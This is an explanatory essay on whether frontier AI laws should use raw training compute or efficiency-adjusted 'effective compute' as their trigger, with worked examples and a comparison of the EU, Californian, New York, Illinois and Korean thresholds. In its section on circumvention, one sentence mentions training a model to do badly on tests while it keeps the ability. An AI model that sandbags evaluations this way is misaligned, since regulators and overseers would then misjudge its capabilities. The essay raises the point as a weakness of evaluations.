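# Raw training FLOP or effective compute as the legal trigger for frontier AI rules

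## How AI laws count computation, and what effective compute adds

AI laws in Europe, Asia and the United States impose their strictest duties only on developers of the largest models, which are identified by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. The South Korean government also drafted its rules around 10^26. Developers above the threshold have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks or reporting serious incidents to a public office.

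The number of operations used in training is a convenient legal trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because more operations have usually produced a more capable model. The second reason weakens with time because researchers keep improving their training methods, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year while the legal threshold stays the same. One proposed remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number of operations for how well the developer used them.

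### Operations and training compute

An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers (the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part), so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In these laws, a FLOP figure is always a total number of operations. It is easy to confuse with the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise, which is a speed.

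Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, show how the speed turns into a total. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, can do 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20. By that arithmetic ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach the EU's 10^25 and a full year to reach California's 10^26. (Real runs take longer, since no chip works at its rated speed the whole time.)

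Nearly all of these operations go into one loop. A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged so that text goes in and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out. During training the computer runs a token (a short word or part of a word) through the parameters to get a prediction, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. After each batch of text it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs about four. Engineers therefore use the approximation

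C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that go through the model in training. (For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the active part.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it lands just over.

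A developer can make this calculation from the design alone, before renting any chips. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (not Heim and Koessler's paper of the same title), describes both this method and one that uses the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. The two methods should roughly agree, so an outside checker can compare their results.

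Regulators care about total training compute because of scaling laws. These describe a pattern found in many experiments, in which a model's loss, its average error when predicting text, falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and people can misuse a more able model for more things or rely on it more heavily. On Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, largely because developers spent more money on it.

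Training compute is only loosely related to danger, though. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a time, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss improves gradually. So a tenfold increase in compute does not correspond to a known improvement in any particular skill. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well institutions cope when they try. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

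Laws also have to specify which computation counts toward C. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run on a huge body of text, and then train the model further. They fine-tune it on narrower examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that the law should count only pre-training, because the scaling laws described pre-training and fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model). Legislators chose a broader count. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

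For example, a developer who uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The developer would be under it if only pre-training counted. Later developments have supported the broader count. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers got more of their gains from later stages. They proposed counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters. Heim co-wrote both papers.

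### Algorithmic efficiency and the multiplier

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given number of operations. It rises when researchers find a better model architecture or training algorithm, and estimates of how fast it rises each year differ. It does not depend on the price of chips. Operations per dollar on the processors used for machine learning have doubled about every two years, which lets more developers afford a run of 10^25 operations but does not make the resulting model more capable.

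Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission is to amend the threshold in the light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. They are right if it means cheaper computation, because a lower price doesn't change the number of operations in a training run. Effective compute adjusts only for algorithmic efficiency.

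The definition needs a baseline recipe, meaning a reference training method fixed at some date. The efficiency multiplier A is the number of operations the baseline recipe would need to match a model's performance, divided by the number the developer actually used. Effective compute E is then

E = C × A

with C the raw training compute as before.

Take an invented model that a developer trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 operations. Tests show that it performs as well as a model trained by the standard recipe of 2024 would with 1.2 × 10^26. The multiplier is 1.2 × 10^26 divided by 2 × 10^25, which is 6, and the effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26. On the raw count the model is at a fifth of California's threshold, so the developer owes nothing under that law on account of this model. On the effective count it is 20 percent over. (In the EU it is above 10^25 either way.)

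The multiplier A can also fall below 1. If a developer uses a poor method for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and gets a model that the baseline recipe could have matched with 8 × 10^25, A is 0.4. The model is then well above the raw threshold but below the effective one.

Something slightly odd happens when the formula is written out. Let B stand for the operations that the baseline recipe would need. Then A is B / C, and

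E = C × (B / C) = B.

Effective compute is the raw operation count multiplied by A, the number of times more operations the 2024 recipe would need to match the new one. If A is calculated from the trained model's performance, the raw count cancels, and a threshold of 10^26 effective operations tests whether the model does at least as well as the 2024 recipe would with 10^26 operations. An equivalent-performance clause, which is statutory wording that covers a model below the operation count if it performs like models above it, has nearly the same effect without the multiplication. Multiplying by A is useful when someone estimates A separately, for instance by comparing the old and new recipes in small test runs, and then applies it to a large run that has not happened yet.

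E depends on the reference method and the measure of performance, because B does. If the baseline in the example had been a later recipe, twice as efficient as the 2024 one, the same model would have had a multiplier of 3 and an effective compute of 6 × 10^25, back below California's threshold. Performance could be measured by the loss or by a benchmark score, and the two may give different multipliers.

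Post-training enhancements, which improve a model's capabilities after the main training run through methods such as reinforcement learning or better prompting, widen the gap between the raw and effective figures. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose the developer in the example uses an enhancement that adds 1 percent to the operation count and improves the model as much as five times the training compute would. C rises only from 2 × 10^25 to 2.02 × 10^25, while E rises from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26.

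A regulator could partly get the same result by periodically lowering the raw threshold. For a developer with a multiplier of 6, a threshold of 10^26 effective operations is the same as one of about 1.7 × 10^25 raw operations. But applying that lower raw threshold to all developers assumes they all have a multiplier of 6. A developer with a poorer recipe and a multiplier of 2 who uses 3 × 10^25 raw operations would have to comply, even though its effective compute is only 6 × 10^25. An effective compute threshold uses each developer's own multiplier, which someone has to measure.

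### The thresholds in late 2026

None of the laws in force, or about to be, contains a multiplier. All of them use C.

In the EU, Article 51(2) of the *EU AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", unless the developer rebuts this. The developer must then notify the Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. This chapter of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not roll back any duty already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, rather than the Act itself, set a much lower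 figure of 10^23 FLOP as an indicative sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the federal government of models above that threshold and to share their safety test results. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators adopted its 10^26 threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". This wording is slightly better than the EU's, which refers only to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to use the broader term in case training moves to other kinds of arithmetic.

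The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines anyone who trains a model above its compute threshold as a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large frontier developers", and they must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

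The RAISE Act that New York's Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had both an operation count and a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it also covered models that a developer made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute for that cost more than $5 million. Distillation needs far fewer operations than training from scratch, so this clause could cover models below the operation count. Hochul had negotiated an amendment that replaced much of the text, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has California's definition of a covered model. The amended text, in a bill before the New York State Senate (2026), contains neither the cost condition nor the distillation clause.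 Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois followed in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same 10^26 threshold in its definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies one real addition, a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The audit and framework requirements start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

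South Korea's row in the table is the least certain because its 10^26 figure comes from drafts. The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the figure from the science ministry's legislative notice for the decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* takes it from a draft safety notice that adds risk-based criteria to the count. The Korean threshold includes exactly 10^26, while the American ones start just above it, but this should make no practical difference.

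| Law | Operation count | Other conditions | Who may change the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | General-purpose models; the developer may rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the count | The Commission, by delegated act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose status | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication only | The model can generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
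| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The Legislature; the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Same revenue condition; the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at accredited colleges is exempt | The Legislature; an office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend updates in yearly reports from 2028 |
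| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The General Assembly, since the number is in the statute |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative (draft figure) | Risk-based criteria in a draft ministry notice | The government, by amending the decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None for the general threshold | The Secretary of Commerce, while the order was in force |

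The last column matters because a raw compute threshold keeps pace with better training methods only if somebody changes it. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in the existing law, and Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvement among the grounds for a change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, describes a similar clause, under which the Attorney General would have redefined the covered developers by regulation, with a yearly review. Legislators later replaced the clause with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the Legislature is free to ignore.

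Under the statute, the department's recommendations should keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development. The department also has to consider whether developers can find out before training that the law will cover them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. An effective-compute threshold in California would have to do reasonably well on all of these criteria. They conflict, because the raw count does well on the practical ones but gets worse each year at identifying frontier models. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until June 2026.

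The dispute is over what should trigger legal duties for frontier AI. Some, including Heim and Koessler, would keep raw training compute because developers can calculate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They would have regulators revise the threshold as methods improve. Others favour effective compute, or an equivalent-performance clause, so that the duties depend on what a model can do, even if it took little compute to train. Still others would use neither measure and base the duties on, for example, tested capabilities or company size.

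## The case for a raw operation count

Defenders of the raw count mostly accept that it is a poor measure of danger. They think it only has to pick out the models worth a closer look, and that its practical advantages make it the best measure for that job. Heim and Koessler gave the fullest version of this case in 2024, when they compared eleven metrics on seven features. These are their ratings for the raw count, effective compute and capability evaluations, which test what a model can do.

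| Feature | Raw training compute | Effective compute | Capability evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Measurable before development and deployment | Yes | Before deployment only | Before deployment only |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium |
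| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

Heim and Koessler call this a first-pass ranking. The ratings are their own judgements, and their text is sometimes more critical than the table. For example, they rate effective compute "Medium" for difficulty of circumvention but discuss it under the heading "Easy to circumvent".

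### Where the ratings come from

The raw count gets only a medium rating for correlation with risk because compute correlates only loosely with lower loss, lower loss with capability, and capability with risk. A capability evaluation avoids the first two steps. Effective compute tracks risk as well as the performance measure used to calculate its multiplier, such as a benchmark or loss. If the measure is loss, Heim and Koessler think effective compute does no better than the raw count. That is doubtful over several years, because better training methods lower the loss reached with a given number of operations, and only effective compute reflects that improvement. Their own table also rates loss above raw compute for correlation with risk.

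The raw count is easy to calculate, as the previous section showed. There was no standard method for calculating it in 2024, but compute was growing so fast that Heim and Koessler thought the exact details were not critical. Effective compute requires the same count and a multiplier, and researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use for the multiplier, when in the model's life to take it, or which prompting techniques to allow. Evaluations have similar problems. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the score a lot, and a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

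The high rating for difficulty of circumvention assumes that the training method stays the same. A developer who cuts operations without improving the method gets a weaker model, which gives regulators less reason to worry. Loopholes remain, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) assumes that one of them, building a large model out of a smaller trained one, saves 20 to 76 percent. Benchmark results are easier to manipulate than an operation count, because a developer can choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on tests while it keeps the underlying ability.

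Outsiders can verify the raw count because companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses them without seeing the model or its training data. But the "High" rating describes what regulators could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, and in all of them governments rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Verifying effective compute would probably require more access to a developer's secrets, and publishing the figure could show rivals how far the developer's research has advanced.

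Raw operation counts, effective compute and evaluations all need updating. Regulators have reason to lower a raw-count threshold when training methods improve, and to raise it when chips get cheaper or evidence shows that models of a given size are safe. Effective compute already accounts for better training methods, but regulators would still have to revise its threshold if, say, society became better at defending itself. Evaluations go out of date as models become too capable for the benchmarks.

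### Why a crude filter can be enough

On these ratings the raw count does best on almost every practical feature, although effective compute needs updating slightly less often. But the raw count does worst on the most important feature, correlation with risk. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that such a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, and that regulators should reserve burdensome, lasting ones for better measures. So a developer who crosses the operation threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards required would then depend on the results. Some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, can also start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

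Other laws already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments start by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and a fuller assessment follows only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. User numbers are easy to establish and help the regulator decide where to look first, though the threshold does not imply that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that size.

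The main reason for choosing the raw count over a more accurate measure is that a filter also has to work early. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that will last several months. Someone could steal the partly trained model at any point, so security has to be in place when the run starts. If the duty depended on an evaluation, the developer would learn that the model needed protection only after it had been on the company's servers for weeks or months. The developer knows the planned operation count from the beginning, because companies estimate how long a run will take before committing tens of thousands of chips to it. Effective compute has the same problem as evaluations if the multiplier comes from the trained model's performance. Developers could forecast that performance, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

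The argument for an early measure is stronger for some duties than for others. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and must keep the model secure. California's frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and evaluation results could be available by then. An early measure still helps a Californian developer plan, but California would lose less than the EU by using a later one.

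The EU's duties also go further than Heim and Koessler's scheme, since developers whose models exceed the operation threshold must reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler think the codes of practice under the Act should settle which safeguards each model needs, based on its test results. But they approve of the developer's right to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, which can exempt a harmless model that exceeds the threshold.

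### The lawyers' version, and the argument from cost

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law and AI, makes a similar case. Heim is one of its four authors, so it is not independent support. It lists six advantages, which nearly match the features in the table: the raw count correlates with capability, is essential to training, is objective, is available in advance, can be checked afterwards, and indicates how much money a developer has. Like Heim and Koessler's paper, it treats the count as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

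The lawyers want regulators to be able to change the threshold quickly, for instance by putting a new figure into effect before taking public comments. They also think a court could use the operation count where no threshold applies. If someone sued a developer for harm that its model caused, a very large training run could be evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

Pistillo and colleagues discuss defining the threshold in effective compute as an alternative to updating it. A legislature could set it at, say, 10^25 operations "of 2023-level effective compute", much as a pension can be fixed in the prices of a given year. They object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that it would adjust the threshold only for better training methods. A threshold may need to move for other reasons, such as better protective measures.

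One argument for a raw threshold is that it falls on developers who can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so few runs would be regulated.

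An effective-compute threshold would weaken this connection. The hypothetical developer from the previous section, with 2 × 10^25 raw operations and a multiplier of 6, would spend about $14 million on chips at Heim and Koessler's prices. Under a threshold of 10^26 effective operations, it would have the same duties as a competitor that spent $84 million using the 2024 recipe. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to spare small companies, though someone who cares mainly about what the model can do will think it is correct.

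The raw count doesn't track cost forever either. At the rate computation has been getting cheaper, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and a threshold of 10^26 would then cover far smaller companies. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a condition in dollars, as the California Legislature did in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. California's present law has a revenue condition for the heaviest duties. That condition would protect small developers equally well with an effective-compute threshold, so cost is now a weaker argument for a raw count in California than it was in 2024.

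### The advice on effective compute, then and now

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, but they also call it "highly promising" and ask for more research. Their objections are mostly practical. Regulators lack a standard method, access to the models and perhaps the expertise. If researchers agreed on a fixed basket of benchmarks, effective compute could become something like the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. In the meantime, Heim and Koessler think it suits developers' internal use, since developers have the data.

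Neither of them seems to have revised this advice in 2025 or 2026. In the 2025 study for the European Commission, Heim moved from counting only pre-training to the broader count, but it is still a raw count with no multiplier.

Others who reviewed the question in those years mostly kept the raw count too, but with less enthusiasm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group for Governor Newsom, advises against using training compute alone and concludes that it may work best, if used at all, as an inexpensive initial filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses when it answers have become more important. It calls for a threshold that can change over time but does not settle on a metric. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on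 AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers support compute thresholds if they are well designed, some would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk, and some would avoid them altogether.

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, is more critical of the raw count. The writers think operations in different stages of training contribute so unequally to capability that the total is becoming a worse guide to it. They still expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and they suggest using the count to identify models that deserve scrutiny, which is close to Heim and Koessler's view.

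### Dangerous models below the threshold

One objection is that a filter that lets dangerous models through has failed at its only job. The two-stage scheme makes this worse in one respect, because later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold but are never run on a dangerous model below it.

Such models are possible for several reasons. One is specialisation. Researchers once turned MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, round to look for toxic molecules, and according to Pistillo and colleagues it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Another is training that adds a lot of ability for few operations. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a later model that had extra reasoning training and spent longer on each answer. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, while the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's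 pre-training compute. (Epoch AI is guessing that o1-high was built on GPT-4o.)

A model can also gain ability after training if it does more computation for each answer, which researchers call inference scaling. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more compute per answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing law attaches duties to the compute used for answers.

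For specialised models, defenders of the raw count mostly rely on other rules. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether even a separate, lower threshold would work for biology, because biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, and a threshold that low would cover a great many developers. The raw count is therefore of little use for specialised models, and Heim and Koessler don't claim otherwise.

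Defenders of the raw count have better evidence on inference scaling. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores across models. It finds that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens per answer, and that the benefit of extra tokens levelled off. On one set of science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger ones reached with 111,300. The post describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its figures give about 14 times. Larger models are often newer and have better recipes, so some of the advantage attributed to raw compute may come from algorithmic progress. A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day avoids most of this problem. The larger had nine times the training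 compute and did better at every setting. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on compute thresholds, so its conclusion suits the host. Ord also thinks regulators need not abandon the thresholds, because large models benefit from inference scaling too.

Another reply is that the largest runs give early warning. Pistillo and colleagues hope that if dangerous abilities appear there first, developers and governments will have time to study them and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. That would help society as a whole, though smaller developers that catch up would still have no duty to test their models.

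Regulators can also set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements after pre-training. The developer with 2 × 10^25 operations and a multiplier of 6 is under a threshold of 10^26 but over a threshold of 10^25, so the objection weakens the American threshold more than the European one. The lower threshold covers more companies and more harmless models, which is tolerable if the duties are light.

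The law needs another way to cover models that the operation count misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. California's SB 53 has no such provision, and Ord notes that the EU Act would allow a switch to capability thresholds but SB 53 would not.

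## The case for effective compute or equivalent performance

People who want the law to account for training efficiency usually start from fairness between developers. They argue that developers of equally capable models should have the same duties, however many operations each model took to train. A raw count breaks this rule whenever some developers train more efficiently than others.

### Two models of equal capability

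Two hypothetical companies release models in the EU in the same month. OldCo trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, using a method that is a few years old. NewCo had a better method and needed only 8 × 10^24. Testers find the two models equally capable. If OldCo's method is the baseline, NewCo's efficiency multiplier is 3.75, and both models have an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 operations.

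The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so OldCo has all the systemic-risk duties and NewCo has only the lighter ones that apply to any general-purpose model. If the models could help someone build a weapon, they would help equally well, but only OldCo has to check for this risk. OldCo could also get below the threshold by retraining its model with NewCo's method, but that would not make the model safer.

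The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended an equivalent-performance test in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), about the vetoed California bill. Early drafts of the bill covered any model that performed like one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics thought this too broad, because smaller models would eventually reach that level. Mowshowitz accepted that by 2027 models in the 10^25 range might perform like GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, but he wrote that their size "does not change what they can do". In his view, legislators had picked 10^26 only as the best available proxy for advanced capabilities.

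The best reply is that equally capable models may not be equally risky, because defences can improve. A model that can break into most companies' networks this year may be much less dangerous in three years if the companies have used similar models to fix their software. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves.

This is a good objection to holding developers to one level of capability for many years, but it does little to justify treating OldCo and NewCo differently, since their models come out in the same month and face the same attackers and defences. "Upper limit" also seems too strong. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that attackers may become more numerous, or that AI may help attackers more than defenders. A model of the same capability would then become more dangerous, and the threshold might have to fall faster than methods improve.

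Another reply is the cost argument from the previous section. At the same prices, OldCo spent about $21 million on chips and NewCo about $5.6 million. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), objected that the bill would cover startups as well as large corporations, whatever their compute budget. Neil Chilson thought the equal-performance wording was meant to deny smaller competitors cheaper compliance. Mowshowitz answered that the aim was safety, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of the cost of the compute.

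In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that safety testing would probably add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a GPT-5-level model, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the equal-performance wording matters most for cheap models. On Alexander's estimate, testing a $200 million model would cost up to $2 million, and the same tests could add a third to NewCo's chip bill. So the claim that compliance is cheap is weaker for NewCo than for OldCo.

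The early drafts of SB 1047 would have lightened this burden. According to Mowshowitz, they let a developer claim an exemption from most duties if its model was weaker than one that already had an exemption. A company slightly behind OldCo could therefore have relied on OldCo's safety results, and only developers whose models exceeded the tested level would have had to do the expensive work themselves.

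### Three ways to cover the cheaper model

A legislature could give NewCo the same duties as OldCo in any of three ways. It could set the threshold in effective compute, such as 10^25 operations under a named baseline recipe. It could keep the raw count and add an equivalent-performance clause. Or it could keep the raw count alone and lower the threshold as methods improve. A 3.75-fold gain in efficiency would lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 2.7 × 10^24.

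The three options treat OldCo and NewCo alike but differ on other developers. Suppose a third company, SmallCo, uses OldCo's method for a run of 5 × 10^24 operations and gets a weaker model.

| Trigger | OldCo (3 × 10^25, old method) | NewCo (8 × 10^24, new method) | SmallCo (5 × 10^24, old method) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count of 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Effective compute of 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
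| Raw count of 10^25 plus equivalent-performance clause | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Raw count lowered to 2.7 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Few writers have argued for putting an effective-compute threshold in a statute, but it has advantages. A company can estimate its effective-compute multiplier from small training runs before starting a large one, and a single number is easier to apply than a list of tests.

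The equivalent-performance clause had more public defenders because it was in a real bill. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could "reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks as one trained with that much in 2024. The committee said the aim was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harms as training became more efficient.

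The clause referred to expected performance, so a developer could in principle have applied it before training. The developer would have needed to know how its method compared with the methods of 2024. That is nearly the same information as an efficiency multiplier, although the developer would not have had to calculate one exactly.

The committee thought the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Alexander replied that a state department would issue guidance and judges would settle the hard cases, as they do with other laws. He preferred not to name benchmarks in the statute, since developers can fake a good or bad result on any particular one.

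Lowering the raw FLOP threshold has the most support in recent work. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below a threshold, the threshold "must be lowered". It is hard to know by how much. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To cover the same capability after two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 at the low estimate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the high one. A single A100 chip could do the smaller amount in about fifteen weeks at its rated speed. No regulator could watch every run of that size, and the paper accepts that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point if efficiency kept improving.

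*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the operation limit based on capability evaluations, rather than relying on a published rate. For example, if the panel found that models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could now do what once took 10^25, it could lower the limit to match. Developers would still know before a run whether it was over the limit. The white paper rejects evaluations as the trigger itself because they cannot cover every risk, including the unknown ones.

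Lowering the FLOP threshold works well if all developers gain about the same from better methods. That is less likely now that so much of the gain comes after pre-training. Epoch AI thinks regular updates could handle progress in pre-training alone but would probably not be enough for the newer methods. Distillation is an extreme case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A regulator who lowered the threshold thirtyfold to catch models like that would also catch many weak models trained from scratch. An effective-compute threshold or an equivalent-performance clause would exclude most of those.

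### The purpose of the EU threshold

The argument from statutory purpose is strongest in Europe, where legislators defined the target by capability. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. The figure of 10^25 operations appears only in the rebuttable presumption, not in the definition.

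Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls the operation count "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act came into force. It also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art.

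On this view, legislators wanted to regulate capability and used the raw operation count as a stand-in until a better measure was available. If NewCo's model is among the most advanced of its day, it already has high-impact capabilities, and its low count is poor evidence about them. Leaving NewCo out because of the count would defeat the purpose of the presumption.

The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might avoid the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. The company trains a teacher model above the threshold and never offers it in the EU. It then distils the teacher into a student that is nearly as capable but took fewer operations than the threshold, and sells the student in the EU. Fenwick doubts that this would work, because regulators can identify high-impact capabilities by means other than counting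 operations.

That is also the immediate reply to the purpose argument, since the Commission can already designate a model like NewCo's without changing the threshold. But designation is slower and less certain. OldCo's duties begin when its model crosses the compute threshold, and OldCo has to argue for an exemption. For NewCo, the Commission has to notice the model, assess it against criteria such as its training data, users and level of autonomy, and then decide to act. A small team of officials can do this for a few models but would struggle if efficient training became the normal way to reach the frontier.

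The Act's wording also fits a revised raw count or a performance test more naturally than a threshold measured in effective operations. Legislators knew that algorithms would improve, and they responded with a power to amend the raw count and supplement it with benchmarks, but they did not include an efficiency multiplier.

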